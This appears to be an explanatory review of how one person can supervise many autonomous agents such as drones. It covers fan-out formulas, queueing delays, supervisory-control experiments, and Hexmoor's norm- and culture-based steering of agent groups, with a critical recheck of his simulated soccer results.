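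The problem arose partly because the technology was incompatible and partly because the Air Force had modelled its drone squadrons on those for manned aircraft. A fleet of 100 identical drones largely avoids it, because the supervisor has to learn only one control station. A mixed fleet still has the problem unless the different machines accept the same instructions.

### Orders that lead back to a person

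In a military hierarchy, each unit should answer to one commander. Satellite links made this harder, because they let the same drone crews and control stations serve several regions. Air Force planners noted in 2009 that a unit cannot be under the operational control of two regional commanders at once, and that only the president or the secretary of defense can approve a transfer between them. They also worried that if a mission failed and investigators traced the cause back to the original orders, a commander who had only lent the crew might be responsible for an operation he was not directing.

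Similar problems can arise when one operator hands an aircraft over to another. Draper and colleagues call this handover one of the riskiest phases of operation, and say that the incoming operator must understand the situation at least as well as the outgoing one. If each aircraft has one operator at a time, and each handover follows a checklist, investigators can find out who was in control at any moment.

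These reasons are institutional and legal, and they hold up better than the others as the number of agents grows. Someone still has to answer for what 100 drones do, but that person does not have to command them one by one. If the ground station records that the supervisor raised the shared caution setting c from 0.5 to 2 at 10:40, the change can be traced to her just as an order to drone 17 could. Connecting her decision to a particular outcome is harder. Suppose drone 17 takes the valley instead of the ridge and hits a power line. The crash depends on her setting, but also on the drone's own estimates of new ground and risk, and on the scoring rule its designer wrote. If she had ordered drone 17 into the valley, her part in the crash would be much easier to establish.

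Draper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about delegation in general. Operators can give a computer some responsibility for a task, within agreed limits, but people keep the authority to delegate and remain accountable for doing so.

### Is it micromanagement?

Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli called handling individual parts "typical micromanagement", and Egerstedt wrote that the many-to-one relationship "is not sustainable". Both judgements come from researchers who were proposing alternatives. The evidence from engineers and military planners supports the narrower claim that individual control used a lot of people, that early aircraft needed it, and that some of the staffing rules outlasted that need.

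Whether direct intervention is excessive depends on what the machine can do and which part of the flight it is in. An early Predator needed a pilot to land it, so controlling the landing directly was not micromanagement. It is fairer to call it micromanagement when a pilot sits for hours while one Predator flies a pre-programmed route to its patrol area, and Air Force planners wanted to automate much of that time. Egerstedt's objection is about numbers, and the pilot shortage Otto describes supports it, at least for an organisation that wants more patrols than it can find crews for.

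### What direct intervention does well

When a problem affects only one machine, the simplest remedy is to deal with that machine. If the camera on drone 60 fogs up, an operator watching its picture sees the blur at once and can bring the drone home. If the supervisor changes c instead, all 100 drones may search differently, and the camera stays fogged. The gains in Cummings and Thornburg's experiment also occurred when a person could change individual task assignments.

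Watching one machine closely can also reveal a fault before it spreads. The fogged camera on drone 60 may be the first sign of a bad seal on every drone from the same factory. A map of the group's coverage would not show the problem, because it would mark the ground under that drone as searched. Direct handling also keeps operators' skills in use. Draper and colleagues warn that as automation becomes more complex, operators become almost completely separated from the underlying process and may lose the skills they need when something abnormal happens.

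Direct intervention also makes authority clear while the system is running. The operator of drone 60 knows that the decision to bring it home is hers, and she can see whether it follows the command. Nobody has to work out whether a shared setting, the drone's own program or another supervisor made it turn round.

All of this depends on having time to look. A crew of three can watch a single Predator's camera continuously, but a supervisor who checks 100 drones in turn may not notice that one is photographing fog until it has covered several square kilometres.

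## How many agents one person can direct one by one

One person can direct several agents in turn if each can work without help while the person attends to the others. The number of agents depends mainly on how long each one works acceptably unattended and how long the person needs to deal with it. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, called this number fan-out and developed a formula for it.

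### Neglect time and interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time (NT) as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person can then expect to spend bringing it back to its best. While one robot runs unattended, the person can deal with as many others as there are interaction times in its neglect time. Counting the robot itself as well gives

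fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a reconnaissance drone flies acceptably for 60 seconds before it needs a new leg, and the supervisor takes 15 seconds to assign one. In those 60 seconds she can direct four other drones before returning to the first, so her fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. With a sixth drone, each would fly for 75 seconds between orders, 15 seconds too long.

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* from the share of attention each robot takes. Each drone needs 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of a supervisor's time, so 100 drones need 20 supervisors. If one supervisor directed all 100, each drone would work acceptably for only 75 seconds of every 25-minute round and wait almost 24 minutes for its next order, so about five drones would be working acceptably at any moment.

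*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command. Olsen and Wood had first measured how long a robot could run on its own, but the figures were too high because people do not ignore a robot for as long as they could. Their users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave only short errands to robots they did not trust. The two formulas agree when a robot keeps working while the person deals with it, as a car does while its driver steers. If the drones instead hover while the supervisor finishes an order, their activity time is 60 seconds instead of 75, and this formula gives a fan-out of 4.

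Fan-out varies with the supervisor's standards, the environment and the robot's speed. A supervisor who wants a more thorough search must set a higher threshold. The drones then fall below it sooner, so she can direct fewer of them. More obstacles have the same effect. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble. This raises fan-out, although the search may take longer. For reasons like these, Crandall (2009) says the two times are valuable measures but not rich enough, and *Live Document*, a survey of human-robot interaction, treats fan-out as only a guideline for designers.

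The formula also applies only to identical, independent robots. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none performs better or worse because of another. For a mixed team, they instead test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Ten drones that can each wait five minutes pass if each order takes 15 seconds. If one drone can wait only a minute, the team fails, because orders to the other nine take 135 seconds.

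Drones searching an area together are not independent. The formula underestimates how many one person can direct when a neighbour can cover for an idle drone, and overestimates it when an idle drone blocks a neighbour's way.

### Time spent waiting

The basic formula describes a supervisor who notices every problem at once and never has two at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the person (WT):

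fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Vehicles wait for two main reasons. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two vehicles need help at once, one has to queue. The operator may also have lost situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next) and may not realise that a vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell include in IT the time the operator spends understanding the problem and choosing a remedy.

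If each drone waits 15 seconds before the supervisor gets to it, her fan-out is 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3, and 100 drones need 34 supervisors instead of 20. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can control, not an exact prediction.

### How effort grows with the group

Some commands take the same effort for 10 drones as for 100. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Katia Sycara and Michael Lewis sort the work of controlling robots by how it grows with the number of robots, n. They borrow the notation computer scientists use to describe how a program's running time grows with the size of its input.

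- Constant effort, O(1): one command covers any number of robots. An operator who outlines an area on a map for all of them to search does the same work however many there are.
- Proportional effort, O(n): each robot needs the same amount of attention. Setting routes one by one and approving targets are tasks of this kind.
- Faster than proportional effort, O(>n): the operator has to coordinate the robots with one another. When one robot pushes a corner of a box, the operator must have another push the opposite corner to keep the box straight, and then return to the first.

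Fan-out describes the proportional class of tasks, where the supervisor's work grows in proportion to the number of agents. Coordination is harder because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. The supervisor does not have to check pairs that are too far apart to collide, such as drones at opposite ends of a ten-kilometre square. If each drone can interfere with only four neighbours, 100 drones have 200 pairs to check, and that number grows in proportion to the group. It grows faster when any agent can affect any other, as in an attack where all have to arrive together. Sycara and Lewis do not give an exact rate, but they cite earlier experiments suggesting that an operator would find this kind of control extremely difficult with even a few robots.

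Keeping the operator's effort constant as robots are added requires robots that can coordinate themselves, and the operator can find it hard to make them do anything their designers did not plan for.

### Experiments with several vehicles

In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell review, operators in simulations controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. The numbers vary partly because the vehicles differed in how much they could do by themselves.

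Olsen and Wood compared three kinds of simulated robot with the same controls. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots glanced off obstacles as long as they could still get nearer to their goal. Planning robots detected obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a way round them. Paid volunteers tested the robots individually at first, but some made little effort and their fan-out was low. Olsen and Wood then held races with cash prizes, in which eight people each had 18 robots to find ten targets in a maze. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

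| Type of robot | Obstacles over 35% of the maze | Obstacles over 22% | 35%, on a smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Even with the best robots in the easier maze, people kept only about half of their 18 robots busy. Fan-out also fell as the robots got faster, dropping from 4.44 at the slowest setting to 1.62 at the fastest for the bouncing robots. With the fastest simple robots it was 0.89, so the players could not keep even one busy all the time. Part of the shortfall came from the task, because the robots had less to do once they had found most of the targets. The figures therefore understate what the players could have handled in a larger maze.

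People managed more vehicles when they gave only high-level instructions. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a simulation in which each operator supervised eight, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles, with 13 or 14 participants in each condition. Whether new targets came up every four minutes or every two, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12. They cite similar results from air traffic control, where performance declined significantly beyond 16 aircraft. None of these people steered anything by hand, so relieving operators of manual control does not remove the limit.

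Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting directly. They had 12 people, mostly officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated aircraft that attacked air defences. Every participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Groups of three used different displays:

1. a text table of each aircraft's schedule;
2. the same schedule as a coloured timeline;
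3. a timeline on which the computer also marked busy periods and recommended ways to relieve them;
4. a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

The aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds for the operator to notice that they needed help, against 35 seconds in the queue. When Cummings and Mitchell put all the waiting times from the busier session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. The people who received recommendations concentrated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft and could not effectively control even the four they had. With three people for each display, the exact percentages are not reliable, but the danger that a helpful display will absorb the operator's attention is plausible.

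Cummings and Mitchell also called the operators who kept handling the aircraft "in-the-loop" and those with automatic firing "on-the-loop". Their March 2008 paper used "on-the-loop" in roughly its veto sense a year before Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli proposed the term for the group-level role.

A group can exceed the calculated fan-out without performance collapsing. Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot declined smoothly as teams grew. They suggest that an operator can be flexible about the threshold, giving each robot more time in quiet periods and leaving it alone longer in busy ones. A supervisor with six drones and a fan-out of five would therefore get a slightly worse search from each drone.

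*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes two more recent studies that changed the number of drones between tasks. Workload stayed the same or fell after a small increase, and tended to rise after a small decrease. When the number went up by eight, workload showed no clear change but accuracy fell. The researchers are cautious about the drop in accuracy, which appeared only with the larger changes. If the drop is real, a steady workload does not prove that an operator is coping with a larger group.

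Armed forces were slow to match the ratios that people managed in simulations. Défense Nationale Canada's *HRI Literature Review* (2012), which covered 53 publications, concluded that no military yet had one operator controlling several robots. Even the US Air Force's four-Predator arrangement needed more people than aircraft. US civil aviation rules still bar one person from flying several small drones without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026).

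### Handling only the exceptions

A supervisor can direct far more drones if they choose the legs of their own routes and call her only when something goes wrong. If each drone calls once every half hour and each call takes 15 seconds, a drone takes less than 1 per cent of her time instead of 20 per cent. But 100 drones would still take 25 minutes of every 30, and 200 would need 50 minutes, which is more than she has. Handling only exceptions cuts the work per drone by a factor of about 24, but her total work still grows in proportion to the number of drones.

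She would also start to perform worse before she was busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, she would reach 70 per cent at 84 drones.

One reason is that queues grow much faster than the workload. If calls come at random and all take equally long, queueing theory gives an average wait of

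IT × u/(2(1 − u))

where u is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 84 drones (u = 0.7) a caller waits 17.5 seconds on average. With 100 drones it waits 37.5 seconds, and with 114 drones (u = 0.95) it waits over 140 seconds. An extra 30 drones have increased the workload by about a third and the wait eightfold.

The calls may also come in clusters. If a squall makes 40 drones call at once, the last waits almost ten minutes, even if the supervisor was idle beforehand.

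Deadlines make this worse when the machine acts unless someone stops it. In its automatic mode, the American Patriot air-defence system gives an operator about 15 seconds to reject a launch. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to rule out a false target or identify a friendly aircraft. If two launches come up at the same time and the operator spends all 15 seconds on one, the other goes ahead unexamined.

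Operators with a veto can also lose track of the situation. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, estimated capacity fell least, by 36 per cent, in the group that could veto automatic firing. The veto saved these operators work, but they still had to plan routes and monitor every aircraft, and vehicles still waited when the operators didn't notice a problem.

### Can the limit be raised?

Designers can make the agents more capable, give the supervisor a better interface or divide the agents among several people. All three help, and they may be enough for a group of moderate size. The table shows what some of these changes would do for the drones if each drone waits 15 seconds for attention.

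| Change | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Drones run twice as long unattended | 120 s | 15 s | 5 |
| Orders take half as long | 60 s | 7.5 s | 3.7 |
| Orders take no time at all | 60 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Drones run for 49.5 minutes unattended | 2,970 s | 15 s | 100 |

Better autonomy has the most potential to raise fan-out, because neglect time can grow almost without limit. The planning robots in Olsen and Wood's races had over three times the fan-out of the simple ones. But a more capable robot can also take longer to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of one that accepts goals written as formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing its instructions could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off.

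Autonomy can add to the waiting too. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011), pairs of operators controlled 24 robots, either splitting them 12 each or sharing all 24. Automatic route planning improved the results but may have weakened the operators' situation awareness. A drone that seldom needs help also leaves its supervisor with little to do but watch, and Cummings (2014) points out in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people find it hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

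Greater autonomy raises the limit on how many drones one person can direct, but doesn't remove it as long as each drone still needs some attention. If the drones can go 49.5 minutes without attention but their batteries last only half an hour, none of them needs an order in flight. The limit then disappears, but the person no longer intervenes directly.

A better interface saves less time than one might expect. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a robot, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Entering the command was a minor part of this time when people had several robots, though good displays can help with the other parts. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality map for supervising drones, notes that many existing interfaces split the information between camera feeds, flight data and flat maps, so operators have to assemble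 the picture in their heads and may also have to rotate it to match the way a drone is facing. In Olsen and Wood's races, a smaller screen that players had to scroll raised the effort per robot by 25 to 46 per cent.

Faster orders don't help much if the drones spend most of the time waiting for the supervisor to notice them. As the table shows, even instantaneous orders would raise her fan-out only to 5. To raise it further, the interface would also have to shorten the wait, for example by showing her which drone needs help most.

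Sycara and Lewis tested this approach in simulated search and rescue, where robots reported their own faults. When repair times varied, a display that put the quickest repair first matched the best alternative on every reported measure, although some differences were only marginally significant. Doing the quickest repairs first lets an operator finish more of them in an hour, but it does not reduce the total work, and the slowest repairs may wait longest.

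Adding people works well when the agents are independent. Each new supervisor with a fan-out of 5 can take on five more drones, so 20 people can direct 100, and 200 people can direct 1,000. If supervisors share the drones as a pool, the queue can also be shorter because whoever is free can take the next call, but that person may know nothing about the drone's recent history. When agents depend on one another, their supervisors must also coordinate. Adding supervisors lets the organisation direct more agents without raising the number each person can direct, and the wage bill grows with the group.

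All three replies leave the total work proportional to the number of agents, as long as each agent sometimes needs a person. A constant-effort command removes that dependence for tasks that one instruction can settle. A supervisor who outlines a search area for 100 drones could do the same for 1,000. The field exercises with 100 robots are consistent with a fan-out of five, because their commander chose plays instead of steering each vehicle. But constant-effort commands cannot fix a fault in a single machine, such as a fogged camera. Someone still has to deal with each fault, and a larger group will have more.

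## Steering agents through shared norms and cultural traits

A supervisor can direct 100 drones with one instruction only if all of them respond to the same thing. Henry Hexmoor, a computer scientist at Southern Illinois University Carbondale, looked for that common element in human societies, where people share rules, roles and attitudes. He and his students simulated groups of agents with similar features and let a supervisor change those features.

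Crosby (2006), writing for the university's news service, reports that Hexmoor had been trying since the 1980s to express social and psychological behaviour in software. Crosby gives the example of a busy campus footpath, where people converging on a crossing adjust their speed and direction slightly, signal where they are going, and usually avoid a collision without anyone directing them.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for much of this work. Southern Illinois University's *Research Publications*, a list of Hexmoor's papers, names the laboratory as sponsor of the paper that proposed "Man On The Loop" and of a 2010 paper on cultural traits. Hexmoor's *Oversight of Reorganization in Massive Multiagent Systems* (2011) acknowledges a contract with the same laboratory. The list also includes a 2005 paper on the "parametric control" of several unmanned aircraft over hostile territory,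 so his interest in steering aircraft through settings probably predates the phrase "Man On The Loop".

### The 2009 model

In *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems*, the supervisor changes something about the group, and a model of psychology, society and culture determines how the members' behaviour changes in response.

Hexmoor, McLaughlan and Tuli tried this in a "domain-neutral" simulation, whose agents did not represent anything specific, such as drones or satellites. They compared the results with natural systems and concluded that they had validated the parameters of the supervisor's role. The abstract gives no figures, does not name the natural systems and mentions no human participants. If the simulated agents spread out like animals in a herd, for instance, the model may be realistic, but that does not show that a person would find the group easier to supervise.

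A page on Tuli's portfolio site, *MOTL Control Paradigm*, describes a more relevant test. According to the page, the researchers ran scenarios with no intervention, with direct commands and with indirect control, and supervisors who used indirect control managed large systems without overload. Neither the page nor the paper's abstract gives figures for the reduction in workload, and the page does not explain who the supervisors were or how overload was measured. The abstract does not mention the comparison, and describes the lower mental load as a future benefit to supervisors.

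### Two cultural traits as controls

Tuli and Hexmoor (2010), in *Influencing Agent Group Behavior by Adjusting Cultural Trait Values*, applied the idea to military reconnaissance. A group of simulated agents crosses hostile territory while a user changes two cultural traits they all share. The first, uncertainty avoidance, is how uncomfortable people are with the unknown. The second, individualism, is how far they put their own interests before the group's. Both traits come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures on a few numerical scales.

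Users watch the utility of each agent and of the group, where utility is a number for how well things are going. In training, they learn which trait values go with which utilities. They then change the traits to get the utilities they want. According to Tuli's page on the project, *Man On The Loop (MOTL) ISR Supervision* (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), users moved sliders and saw the group's performance in real time.

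The 100 reconnaissance drones can show how such traits might work. Their shared caution setting c already resembles uncertainty avoidance. A second shared setting, i, between 0 and 1, can stand for individualism. This formula is an illustration, not Tuli and Hexmoor's own:

score = i × o + (1 − i) × h − c × r

Here o is the new ground that a leg would add to the drone's own tally, h is the part of that ground that no other drone would otherwise cover, and r is the risk of losing the drone, as before. Suppose c is 1 and drone 17 can fly north (o = 10, h = 4, r = 1), into ground that drone 18 is about to search, or south (o = 7, h = 7, r = 1), where no other drone is going. With i at 0.8, north scores 7.8 and south scores 6, so the drone flies north and duplicates its neighbour's work. With i at 0.2, north scores 4.2 and south scores 6, so it flies south. The choice changes at i = 0.5.

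The two settings can also interfere with each other. Suppose the southern leg is dangerous (r = 4) and the supervisor has set i to 0.2 to reduce duplicated work. With c at 0.5, south scores 5 and north 4.7, so the drone flies south. If she then tries to lose fewer drones by raising c to 2, south scores −1 and north 3.2, so the drone flies north and duplicates its neighbour's search again.

This is one reason a user needs training. Two sliders with ten positions each have 100 combinations. If the supervisor had a slider for each of five traits, there would be 100,000, far too many to try one by one.

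Tuli and Hexmoor call the study exploratory and say that a cultural trait has no meaning outside its context. A supervisor who has learned which trait values work well over open country may therefore need different ones over a town. According to Tuli's page, small adjustments caused significant shifts in the team's behaviour, so the sliders could be easy to move too far.

This simulation comes closest in the programme to supervision as Sheridan defined it, because a person changes the settings while the agents work and sees the effects. It is evidence that people can learn to steer a simulated group through two traits. The abstract omits the number of users and the size of the improvement, and includes no comparison with people who commanded the agents directly.

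### Letting successful traits spread

A supervisor can influence many agents without sending each one a new setting. In *Influencing Massive Multi-agent Systems via Viral Trait Spreading* (McLaughlan and Hexmoor, 2010), agents adopt the traits of their successful peers. An administrator guides this process by giving modified traits to a few influential agents. She finds them through social network analysis, which maps the connections between members of a group.

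The simplest measure of a drone's influence is its number of connections. If drone 40 is in radio contact with 12 others and drone 3 with only two, six times as many drones could copy a new value of c from drone 40 as from drone 3. If each drone passes the new value to three more in the round after receiving it, the number of drones with the value grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40, and all 100 have it after the fourth round. In practice it would spread more slowly, because neighbouring drones have many contacts in common.

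Hexmoor describes "referral networks", in which agents choose contacts that other agents recommend. An agent with a good reputation gains contacts, which then recommend it to others, so some agents can become much better connected than the rest. A supervisor may be able to reach most of the network through a few well-connected agents, although a bad trait could spread from them just as quickly.

This method mixes direct and indirect supervision. The supervisor names drone 40, as she would in direct intervention, but she does so to change the group. The reverse case is drawing a no-fly zone, an indirect method, to turn a single drone.

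She also has less control than with a shared setting. If she raises c for all 100 drones, every drone uses the new value at once, but if she gives it only to drone 40, it spreads only if drone 40 does well by the measure the other drones use. This protects the group from her mistakes, since the drones will ignore a value that works badly, but it becomes a problem when their measure leaves out something she cares about.

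When drones copy their most successful neighbour, they can spread a trait that makes the group search less, because crashed drones are no longer there to compare. Suppose 50 bold drones each search three square kilometres an hour and 50 cautious ones each search two. If 20 of the bold drones crash, the remaining 30 search 90 square kilometres an hour in total, while the cautious drones search 100. Each surviving bold drone still searches more than each cautious one, so the cautious drones would become bolder. To prevent this, the designer would have to count losses against the trait that caused them.

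McLaughlan and Hexmoor tested whether the system could adopt an acceptable configuration by itself, and how easily an administrator could guide it to a better one. Their abstract describes these experiments but doesn't give the results. Even if both tests succeeded, the supervisor would find it harder to tell how cautious the group is than with a shared setting. While a trait is spreading, different drones have different values of c, so she needs to see the whole range.

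### An organisation of roles and departments

Traits change how agents choose their next action. In his 2011 article, Hexmoor turned to the question of which agent should do which job. He models an organisation as a set of four things, written ⟨C, R, D, N⟩:

- C, the capabilities, are basic abilities. Each agent has each capability to some degree D(c) between 0 and 1.
- R, the roles, are jobs. Each role requires a minimum degree of certain capabilities.
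- D, the departments, are fixed numbers of positions, with every agent in a department performing the same role.
- N, the norms, are rules that all the agents share and that govern how they change roles.

A role with the profile ⟨0.1, 0.5⟩ is open to an agent that has at least 0.1 of one capability and at least 0.5 of another. The 100 drones might be divided into departments of searchers, radio relays and trackers. A relay needs a strong radio but not a good camera.

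Agents reorganise by changing roles. Hexmoor's review of earlier work gives several reasons they might have to. The organisation may need a role that no agent holds yet, or an agent may give up its role. An agent may also lose its role through a fault or an attack, and the system may not detect the vacancy. For example, if a relay drone hits a power line, the drones beyond it lose contact, and one of the searchers may have to take its place.

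Three quantities determine how well an agent suits a role. For agent A and role r, they are

fitness(A, r) = the sum of D(c) over the capabilities that r requires

productivity(A, r) = preference(A, r) × fitness(A, r)

utility(A, r) = productivity(A, r) + (1/|r|) × the sum of A's synergies

Preference measures how much the agent favours the role, from 0 to 1. Synergy measures how much one agent helps or hinders another, from −1 to 1. |r| is the number of capabilities the role requires. Hexmoor multiplies preference by fitness for each of an agent's roles and adds up the products.

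An agent with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, in a role that requires both, has a fitness of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If its preference for the role is 0.5, its productivity is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Its synergies with two colleagues are 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.1. Dividing that sum by the number of capabilities, 2, gives 0.05, so the agent's utility is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60.

Utility measures how satisfied the agent is with its role. An agent with high utility keeps its role, while one with low utility looks for another. If the second colleague starts getting in the way and the synergy with that colleague falls to −0.6, the synergies add up to −0.4 and utility drops to 0.35. The agent may then look for another role, although it is as good at the job as before. The organisation's utility is the sum of its agents' utilities.

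Because fitness is a sum, it tends to be higher for roles that require more capabilities. An agent with 0.4 in each of four required capabilities has a fitness of 1.6, higher than the 1.1 in the example, although it is worse at every part of the job than the example's agent. The synergy term also grows with the number of colleagues. With ten colleagues at 0.2 each, the synergy term in the two-capability role would be 1.0, nearly twice the agent's productivity. Using averages would avoid both problems.

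*Reorganization of Massive Multiagent Systems* (Seelam, 2009), a master's thesis that Hexmoor supervised, presents an earlier version of the model. It calculates fitness by dividing the agent's level of each required capability by the level the role requires, then adding up the ratios. If the role requires 0.5 of each capability, the agent in the example has a fitness of 0.6/0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 2.2. This version accounts for how demanding the role is, but it still favours roles with long lists of requirements.

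Hexmoor also simplifies the agents by assuming that they can gain capabilities but never lose them, and that a change in one capability doesn't affect the others. He acknowledges that a knee injury would affect both a footballer's running and ball handling. A drone's capabilities are similarly linked, since a failing battery shortens its range and may weaken its radio.

### Choosing a norm

In this model, the supervisor controls agents mainly through norms. Under the promotion norm, agents improve their capabilities and apply for higher-ranked roles. Under the selfish norm, they consider only their own utility, and under the beneficent norm, they consider only the good of the society. An agent proposes its next role but needs the organisation's permission to take it.

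Hexmoor wanted to model a military commander or team coach who gives an organisation a personal style. The supervisor can see the utility of each agent and of the whole system, and use this information to reconsider the norm. But she may keep a norm that does not produce the highest utility if she has other aims, such as a certain way of working together.

Hexmoor treats the supervisor's choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose effects unfold over time. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. Its main assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In Hexmoor's model, a state combines the current norm with the distribution of agents across departments. He argues that the assumption holds because the supervisor can observe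 the states completely and change them, and because their history does not matter.

The advantage of this model is that it takes account of delayed effects. Well-known methods can then calculate the value of each state, V(s), from the equation

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

R is the immediate reward and P is the probability of reaching state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. Value iteration, which Hexmoor mentions, starts with a guess for every V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

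Suppose that the drones earn a reward of 5 an hour under their current norm and would earn 6 under another, but would earn only 2 in the hour when they change roles. If the supervisor considered only the next hour, she would never change the norm. With γ = 0.9, keeping it is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and changing it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 6/(1 − 0.9) = 56, so she should change it. If she expects the search to end soon and uses γ = 0.5, keeping the norm is worth 10 and changing it only 8, so she should keep it.

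The assumption about history is doubtful because, in the same article, Hexmoor says that agents gain synergy by working together and capabilities by practice. Two teams with the same norm and distribution of roles could therefore develop differently if one has been together longer. Including synergies and capabilities in the state would solve this problem but make the number of states much larger.

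The number of ways to divide agents among departments is already large if it matters which agent is in which department. Ten outfield players can be divided into three defenders, four midfielders and three forwards in 4,200 ways. For 100 drones in four departments of 25, there are about 10^57 ways. If only the number of drones in each department matters, and the departments can be of any size, there are 176,851 possibilities, which a computer can handle. Someone would still have to estimate the probabilities and rewards, and Hexmoor leaves automatic solutions to future work.

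Such a solution would also change the supervisor's role. If the computer calculates the best norm, she may have little to do beyond approving it. She would still have to decide what counts as a reward, for example how many lost drones an extra square kilometre is worth.

### Three cases of simulated soccer

Hexmoor tested the model with a simplified soccer game, without fouls, offside or corners, between two teams of 11 called Italy and Brazil. Each player has a speed, an accuracy with the ball and a kicking distance, and plays as a forward, midfielder, defender or goalkeeper. A role limits what its player can do, so putting a fast player in a slow role wastes his speed. A player with a speed of 6 moves at only 4 in a role that calls for 4, but still moves at 6 in a role that calls for 9.

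The supervisor has two controls for each team. A menu sets the norm before the game starts, and a switch turns reorganisation on or off. She sees the field, the score, and graphs of each team's productivity and utility. Seelam's version of the screen also let her follow a single player and compare that player's productivity in different roles.

There are three norms:

- Attack: four forwards, three midfielders and three defenders.
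- Defend: four defenders, three midfielders and three forwards.
- Self-gain: three forwards, four midfielders and three defenders, with each player trying to maximise his own utility.

When reorganisation is turned on under Attack or Defend, the program checks after 500 clock cycles for players who would be better suited to the favoured department and reassigns roles. Under Self-gain, it replaces players whose productivity falls below their department's average. The program continues until the user stops it.

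Hexmoor reports three cases. The table compares the gap he states between the teams' utilities with the gap that follows from his own figures.

| Norm for both teams | Reorganisation on for | Italy's utility | Brazil's utility | Stated gap | Recomputed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | Neither team | 36.9 | 35.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Attack | Italy | 36.9 | 31.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Self-gain | Brazil | 27.3 | 33.8 | about 5 | 6.5 |

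The discrepancy in the first row is trivial and may be due to rounding. The discrepancy in the third row is larger and understates Hexmoor's own result. Seelam's thesis, which has the same utilities, correctly gives the gap as 6.5. Hexmoor calls the advantage in the third case "nearly 15%" and comparable to the second, which he puts at nearly 17 per cent. Relative to the team without reorganisation, the advantage is 18 per cent in the second case and 24 per cent in the third.

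In both cases the team that reorganised had the higher utility, which favours the algorithm, particularly since a different team reorganised each time. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Italy already led by 1.8 points in the first case. If that lead had carried over, reorganisation would account for 3.9 of Italy's 5.7 points in the second case and for a swing of 8.3 towards Brazil in the third. But the first case used a different norm from the others, so the lead may not have carried over. To measure the benefit, Hexmoor would have needed to run the Attack and Self-gain games with reorganisation off for both teams as well.

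He also concludes that the selfish norm lowered performance by about 8 to 9 per cent. That figure compares Brazil's utility of 33.8 in the third case with Italy's 36.9 in the other two. Brazil's own utility in the first case was 35.1, which would make the drop less than 4 per cent. Even this comparison is weak, because reorganisation was on in only one of the two cases.

It is also unclear whether the reported utilities are averages. Hexmoor describes those in the first case as averages over 1,000 runs, and those in the others as averages over numerous runs. But Seelam reported the same six numbers two years earlier as readings from graphs at 11,400 clock cycles, and did not mention any averaging. Averages would normally differ at least a little from single readings, so perhaps the game hardly varies from run to run, or perhaps one of the two descriptions is wrong. A measure of the spread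 between runs would settle this, but Hexmoor gives none.

### What the soccer results are evidence for

The soccer study tests reorganisation under a fixed norm. It shows that a team can do better by the model's measure when a program moves players to roles that suit them. It doesn't compare a supervisor who chooses norms with one who gives orders to individual players, and it doesn't measure a supervisor's workload.

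In the three cases, the settings stayed the same throughout the game, so a human supervisor had nothing to do once play began. Whoever chose the norm therefore acted as a designer, not a supervisor. A real test of norm selection would have the supervisor change the norm in response to the game, for instance from Attack to Defend when her team takes the lead.

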